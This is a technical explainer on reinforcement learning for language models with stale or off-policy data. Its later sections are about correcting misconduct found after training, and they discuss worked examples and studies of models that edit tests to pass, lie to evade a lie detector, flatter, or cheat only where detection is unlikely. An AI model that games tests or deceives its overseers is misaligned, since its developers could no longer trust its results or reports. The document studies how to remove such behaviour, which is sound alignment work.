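Another reason old successes are easier to reuse than old failures is that a correct solution remains correct whichever policy wrote it, so the model can still learn from it. A failure is informative only while the model is likely to repeat it. Reinforcement also stops naturally as a solution's probability approaches 1, whereas a naive penalty can keep lowering a failure's log-probability without limit.

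Reusing successes still has drawbacks. The buffer holds more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones, and repeated training on a few solutions makes the model's answers less varied. Some successes may also have reached the right answer through bad reasoning. If the trainer applies an importance ratio, a success that the current model is now unlikely to produce gets almost no reinforcement, but leaving the ratio out makes the update less accurate.

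### Demonstrations from a stronger model

Demonstrations make that choice harder, because a stronger model may write solutions that the current model would almost never produce. LUFFY, a 2025 method, adds solutions from DeepSeek-R1 to the groups of responses that GRPO compares. The stronger model's token probabilities are usually unavailable, so LUFFY sets the denominator of the ratio to 1. Each token's weight would then be its probability $\pi$ under the current model, and the unfamiliar steps that the model most needs to learn would have little effect on the update.

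LUFFY therefore replaces $\pi$ in the objective with $\pi/(\pi+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is 0.1. The gradient is

$$\frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla\log\pi$$

The weight is 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.083 for one with probability 0.01. Without the change, the first weight would be 90 times the second. The resulting update is not accurate in the sense used here, but the model learns steps that it would not learn from an accurate update.

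A model can also learn from a stronger one through *on-policy distillation*, in which the student model writes a response and the stronger teacher model supplies its probability $q$ for each token. The advantage of a token is $\log q - \log\pi$, where $\pi$ is the student's probability, so the student learns to favour tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than it does. *AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when these responses are old.

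They found that the trainer should recalculate the advantage with the current student's probabilities. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1. The advantage is −1.61, which penalizes the token. Once training lowers the student's probability to 0.1, the recalculated advantage is zero, whereas the original advantage would keep pushing the probability down.

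With this correction, M2PO and AReaL's decoupled clipping did not consistently improve results further. The asynchronous system processed data 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as a synchronous one and reached similar accuracy. However, the method needs a teacher, and the ordinary reward for a correct answer provides no such stopping point for individual tokens.

### Feedback from deployed products

Developers can also train a model on its users' reactions, but the model may have been updated by the time those reactions arrive. If a company releases a new version every day and users take three days to show whether an answer helped, each reaction is to a model about three versions behind the current one.

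Cursor, which makes a code editor, avoided most of this delay by releasing new model versions quickly. In 2025 it described training Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The training used a policy gradient that needs on-policy data, so Cursor deployed each new version and collected reactions to it before the next update. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours. This is practical when people react within seconds and the product has enough users to fill a batch quickly.

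When feedback takes longer to arrive, the product needs to store the model version, the sampling settings and the probability of every token when it serves the response. Importance ratios can then correct for changes in the model, but not for changes in the users, who may ask for different things once they are used to a better model. Users who react may also differ from those who don't, and waiting only a short time for reactions favours responses that people can judge quickly.

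Product data also lacks GRPO's baseline, because each user normally sees only one response to a prompt. The trainer has to estimate the expected reward another way, such as with a critic. Alternatively, it can fit a reward model to the old reactions and use that model to score fresh responses from the current policy. This makes the update on-policy, but the reward model may misjudge responses unlike those that users saw.

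### A procedure for delayed data

The experiments above suggest a way to set up a run, although nobody has tested the whole procedure together.

1. Set the delay limit and the learning rate together. Try a few combinations and find the smallest product of the two that causes a collapse, then start at half that product or less. Test the chosen setting for at least twice as long as the collapse pattern predicts. If a run at 2 × 10⁻⁷ failed after 160 updates, a run at 10⁻⁷ should last at least 640 before anyone calls it stable.
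2. Log the generator's probability and weight version for every token, along with an identifier for every batch. Record the ratios separately for rewarded and penalised responses.
3. When the queue grows too long, drop the responses that have waited longest. Avoid dropping long responses merely because they took many updates to write. Drop penalised responses if the current model has become extremely unlikely to produce them, but calculate the group's baseline first, so that removing failures doesn't change the other advantages. Check the lengths and rewards of what remains, in case the filter is removing the hard problems.
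4. Generate new responses when the effective sample size of the token weights falls below about one half, or when a small fresh sample shows that the model now writes text the old policy would rarely have written. Stored successes can stay in use for longer, while stored failures need replacing first.

If the reward has collapsed, training on new responses is unlikely to restore it, because the damaged model would generate them. Song and colleagues' unstable runs failed even though their generators were refreshed throughout, in some runs as often as every eight updates. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the decline and continue with a lower learning rate or a shorter delay.

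## Penalising misconduct discovered after the fact

Suppose a coding model in training receives a reward of +1 whenever a failing test passes. Three weeks and several thousand updates later, an engineer discovers that one rewarded response edited the test instead of repairing the program. The stored reward is wrong. The engineer could make it negative and train on the response again, but the data would be very stale, and the model may no longer produce anything like that response.

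### The proposal to revise past rewards

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains a powerful model on human feedback. She describes "training out" bad behaviour, in which developers look for bad actions that earned a positive reward by mistake and change that reward to a large negative value. In the post's appendices, she writes that they might also audit past training for similar cases. She said developers already used interventions of this kind in 2022, and she expected them to remove most ordinary safety problems, such as prejudiced speech.

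In the discussion of the post, she argued that revising rewards would probably become routine, even when nobody suspects misconduct. A developer can reward each response immediately with a best guess and revise the reward as more information comes in. This doesn't slow training down, and the final reward can reflect consequences that take months to appear.

Cotra objects that a model that understands its training might learn to avoid bad actions only when people could plausibly discover and penalise them later. She gives the example of a model that finds a security flaw using hardware knowledge it is fairly confident its developers lack. The threat of a revised reward would not deter it from using that flaw. She also doubts that a late penalty would fully undo the original reinforcement.

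A commenter replied that the model might instead come to value what the feedback usually rewards, such as not hurting people, and would then not care how its rewards were edited. Cotra answered that penalising actions for consequences discovered later would still push the model to care about the longer run, whether it valued reward or something else. Neither had experiments to settle this, and Cotra thought experiments on 2022 models could reveal little about it because those models did not understand their own situation well enough. Her objection also applies to fresh data, since any penalty for misconduct depends on someone detecting it.

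Cotra suggested that a negative update on an old situation and action is functionally the same as changing the original reward. For a policy gradient, that is true only if the weights have not changed since the response was generated, and the discussion did not consider this staleness. The exact alternative is to return to the checkpoint that generated the response, correct the reward and repeat all the training since, which would throw away three weeks of work.

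### How negative the new reward should be

In GRPO, a "large negative value" has side effects on the rest of the group. Suppose the group contained two honest successes, the response that cheated and five ordinary failures, which earned −1 each. These are the advantages for three possible rewards:

| Reward for the cheat | Advantage of the cheat | Advantage of an honest success | Advantage of an ordinary failure |
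|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (original) | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| −1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| −10 | −2.56 | +0.80 | +0.19 |

A reward of −10 lowers the group's average so much that the update reinforces ordinary wrong answers. In this group, any reward below −5 has that effect. An extreme value also has little benefit, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65 in magnitude. A reward slightly below that of an ordinary failure is safer.

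### Three situations the model may be in

Whether penalising the old response helps depends on how the model now behaves in the same situation. It may still cheat in the same way, cheat with different wording, or no longer cheat.

In a small example that separates these cases, the old policy repaired the program 50% of the time, cheated with the recorded wording 40% of the time and with another wording 10%. The table shows four possible current policies and the effect of one penalty on the recorded response. The advantage is −1, and the step size on the logits is 1.

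| Current policy | Recorded cheat | Other cheat | Importance ratio | Total cheating | After a naive penalty | After a weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats as before | 40% | 10% | 1 | 50% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Cheats in other words | 0.4% | 49.6% | 0.01 | 50% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Cheats more, in other words | 0.4% | 69.6% | 0.01 | 70% | 77.5% | 70.1% |
| No longer cheats | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

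If the model cheats as before, the old penalty works well. In the second row, the naive penalty makes the recorded wording about four times rarer but hardly changes how often the model cheats. In the third row, it makes the cheating worse, because the squeezing effect moves probability to the most likely response, which is the other cheat. The weighted penalty does almost nothing in the last three rows, which is appropriate for the model that has stopped cheating but discards a useful warning about the two that still cheat.

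The example exaggerates the separation between wordings by giving each one its own logit. In a real model, wordings share weights, so a penalty on one edit to a test file may also discourage similar edits. It seems less likely to discourage a different trick, such as writing a program that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers.

### Exact wording and kind of conduct

The importance ratio is 0.01 in each of the last three rows because it compares the probabilities of one exact sequence of tokens. The developer wants to know about a kind of conduct, which is a set $C$ of many possible responses. The relevant ratio is

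$$\frac{\pi(C\mid x)}{\mu(C\mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\;\middle|\;y\in C\right], \qquad \pi(C\mid x)=\sum_{y\in C}\pi(y\mid x)$$

In the second row, 80% of the old policy's cheats used the recorded wording, with a ratio of 0.01, and 20% used the other wording, with a ratio of 4.96. The weighted average is 1, which is correct because the model cheats as often as before. When the model has stopped cheating, the ratio is 0.01 for both wordings and for the conduct as a whole.

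Importance weights are still correct on average over everything the old policy wrote, but an investigation usually finds only a few incidents. A cheat can take so many forms that the log may contain none of the ones the model now prefers. A low ratio for a single incident means only that the model would rarely write that text, and the model may still cheat in other ways. Tapers and masks based on the same probabilities have the same limitation.

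### Sampling again from the recorded situation

A developer can find out which case applies by running the current model repeatedly in the recorded situation. If it cheats 5% of the time, 60 new responses have a 95% chance of including at least one cheat. If 100 responses include none, the true rate is probably below 3%. The system must have stored the full prompt, the tool settings and the state of the files, because a model that finds the program already repaired has no test to cheat on.

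The new responses can also serve as training data. They come from the current policy, so penalising those that cheat is an ordinary on-policy update and covers whatever wording the model now uses. In the example, one expected step of size 1 reduces cheating from 50% to 38% in the second row and from 70% to 61% in the third. If the model has stopped cheating, nearly all the advantages are zero and the weights barely change. The incident can then stay in the test suite to detect the behaviour if it returns.

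Sometimes the model reaches the critical moment only after a long series of steps, and starting from the original prompt would rarely bring it there. The developer can then keep the recorded response up to just before the cheat, for instance where the model has seen the test fail, and sample only the continuation. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Seeds*, tested this kind of restart on mathematics and programming. Their method works in cycles:

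1. The current model writes responses for the next $T$ batches.
2. The trainer uses the first batch as it is.
3. For each later batch, it cuts the stored responses short and lets the newest model continue from there.
4. It trains on the new continuations. The old opening can also contribute to the loss, weighted by token ratios, or serve only as context.

The second option in step 4 avoids penalising or rewarding text from an old policy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 48.58 on a programming benchmark after ordinary on-policy training, 50.20 after training with restarts that also trained on the old openings, and 52.19 when the restarts used those openings only as context. Yang, Bi and colleagues also proved that the bias left by a token-ratio correction at any position is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence accumulated over the earlier tokens. Using the old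 text only as context therefore helps most with long transcripts.

This is moderate evidence for fresh sampling. Each configuration was trained only once, and none of the tasks involved misconduct. With the programming settings, the old openings were at most seven updates old, whereas a cheat discovered three weeks later may be thousands of updates old. Where the response was cut also mattered. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, cutting at a fixed fraction of the response gave an average of 54.45 over six mathematics benchmarks, while cutting where the model was most uncertain gave 49.46, below the on-policy score of 53.77.

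Restarting partway through a response also changes the objective. The update is accurate for the reward the model would earn from that point onwards, but it gives the situation more weight than its frequency in normal use would. The developer may want this extra weight when the misconduct is rare and serious.

Fresh sampling has two practical problems. If the model cheats with probability $p$, a fraction $p^G + (1-p)^G$ of groups of size $G$ have the same reward for every response, so they provide GRPO with no training signal. With eight responses and a cheating rate of 99%, this is 92% of groups, so GRPO gets little signal from the model that most needs correcting, unless the trainer uses a critic or a fixed baseline. The developer also has to judge the new responses, so if the first cheat took three weeks to uncover, fresh sampling helps only when the investigation has produced a quicker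 way to recognise the next one.

### Correcting the reward and carrying on

The simplest alternative is to correct the reward function and continue training on-policy, without penalising the old response. In the coding example, the grader could restore the original tests before running them. Editing a test would then no longer help the model pass, however it worded the edit.

This approach needs no stored probabilities or recorded situation, and the update remains accurate for the corrected reward. However, it is slow when the situation is rare. If one training prompt in 10,000 offers a chance to edit the tests and each update uses 128 prompts, such a prompt appears about once every 78 updates. Adding the recorded situation to the training prompts speeds this up, so the two approaches work well together.

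A corrected grader catches only the kind of cheating that the developer has understood. If the model learned a broader habit of exploiting the grader, it may exploit another flaw instead. Penalising the old response has the same limitation, but the corrected grader at least catches every version of the known trick.

### Training on a good response

A penalty discourages the cheat but does not show the model what to do instead. The developer can write an honest response to the recorded situation, or have a model write one, and train the current model to imitate it. In the example, reinforcing the honest repair with one step of size 1 reduces cheating from 50% to 27% in the second row and from 70% to 37% in the third. This training takes probability away from every form of cheating, including forms that nobody has found. It also works when the model always cheats.

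The figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the example has only one honest response, while a real program has many correct repairs. Training on one of them may mostly teach that particular repair, and using several different replacements would reduce this risk. The replacement is also off-policy, and as with demonstrations from a stronger model, the trainer would normally leave out the importance ratio. Pairing the replacement with the recorded cheat in DPO would bring back the old penalty and the risk of displacement, especially if the two responses are similar.

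### Recontextualization

One way to get good responses in the model's own style is to prompt it for them. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) samples responses under one prompt and trains the model on them under another. For example, the generation prompt may tell the model to be honest, while the training prompt tells it to lie or doesn't mention honesty. The reward stays the same, even if it fails to penalise some lies. The aim is to teach the model to behave well even when the prompt allows misconduct.

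This is off-policy even when the model's weights have not changed. Suppose the model lies 80% of the time when told to lie and 10% of the time when told to be honest. Full importance weights would multiply each lie by 8 and each honest response by 0.22. The expected update would then be the same as in ordinary training with the instruction to lie, and the honest prompt would have no effect. The method therefore depends on leaving the mismatch at least partly uncorrected. This makes sense because the reward is flawed, and a fully corrected update would teach the model whatever misconduct that reward favours.

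Azarbal and colleagues tested it in four settings:

| Setting | Model | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an easily gamed score | GPT-4.1-mini | Imitating the best of 50 responses | Less gaming than before training, whereas ordinary training increased it |
| Programming with one incorrect test | GPT-4.1-mini | Imitating the best of several responses | Less cheating on the tests than with ordinary training |
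| Emails checked by a lie detector that catches 70% of lies | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 300 steps of GRPO | Less deception and a higher true reward than with ordinary training |
| A reward that favours flattery | Qwen3-8B-Base | Three rounds of sampling and imitation | Less flattery at about the same quality |

In the first setting, a general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than naming the specific trick, so developers may not have to predict exactly how a model will cheat. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased gaming, whichever prompt was used. Changing the prompt in the wrong direction, by encouraging misbehaviour during sampling but not during training, strongly increased misconduct even when the reward was perfect.

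Recontextualization did worse than ordinary training when the reward was already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the GRPO-trained model deceived in 4.4% of responses after ordinary training and 6.0% after recontextualization, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The true reward was 1.90 and 1.71, respectively. Recontextualization can also weaken instruction following. In the flattery experiment, the model scored 57.6% on a test of following precise instructions after ordinary training and about 55.5% with each of the three changes of prompt. In the lie-detector runs, the model may have learned to ignore instructions, because the training prompt could contain an instruction to lie every time, while only a quarter of the model's responses were deceptive at the start.

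Azarbal and colleagues caution that off-policy responses might reduce the performance of algorithms designed for on-policy data. Only the lie-detector experiments used such an algorithm, and the researchers later found that part of the benefit there came from a regularising effect of GRPO's clipping. Even random instructions could help in those experiments, although the meaning of the instructions still mattered. This makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the contrast between the prompts. The researchers had not yet tested long training runs, in which the model might start responding to both prompts in the same way.

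A related technique, *inoculation prompting*, only adds a request for the misconduct to the training prompt. It has reduced unwanted behaviour in supervised training on fixed data. In the lie-detector runs, instructing the model to lie during both sampling and training worked less well than recontextualization. A reply under the post suggests that the instruction also makes the model lie more often, which offsets the benefit. The reply adds that in Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking, models trained with such prompts still cheated, but the cheating did not generalise to broader misconduct.

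### Applying it to a recorded incident

Recontextualization is mainly a way to keep the reward from reinforcing misconduct, but two suggestions under the post would adapt it to known cases. The first adds an instruction permitting the cheat to the prompt, but only for responses that a monitor has flagged. A developer could treat a recorded incident as a flagged response and train on it as permitted behaviour instead of penalising it. Most of the other data would stay on-policy. However, any subtler cheating that the monitor missed would still receive its full reward under the normal prompt. Azarbal and colleagues had run initial experiments with monitors, but the results were not yet clear.

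The second suggestion is to have the model solve the task in a version of the environment where cheating is impossible, then pair that solution with the version that contains the loophole. For the coding example, the developer would lock the test file, collect honest repairs from the current model and train on them in the original situation, where the file is unlocked. This supplies many replacement responses without anyone writing them. One reply raises the concern that these responses would show no sign of having noticed the loophole, which could teach the model to ignore parts of its situation.
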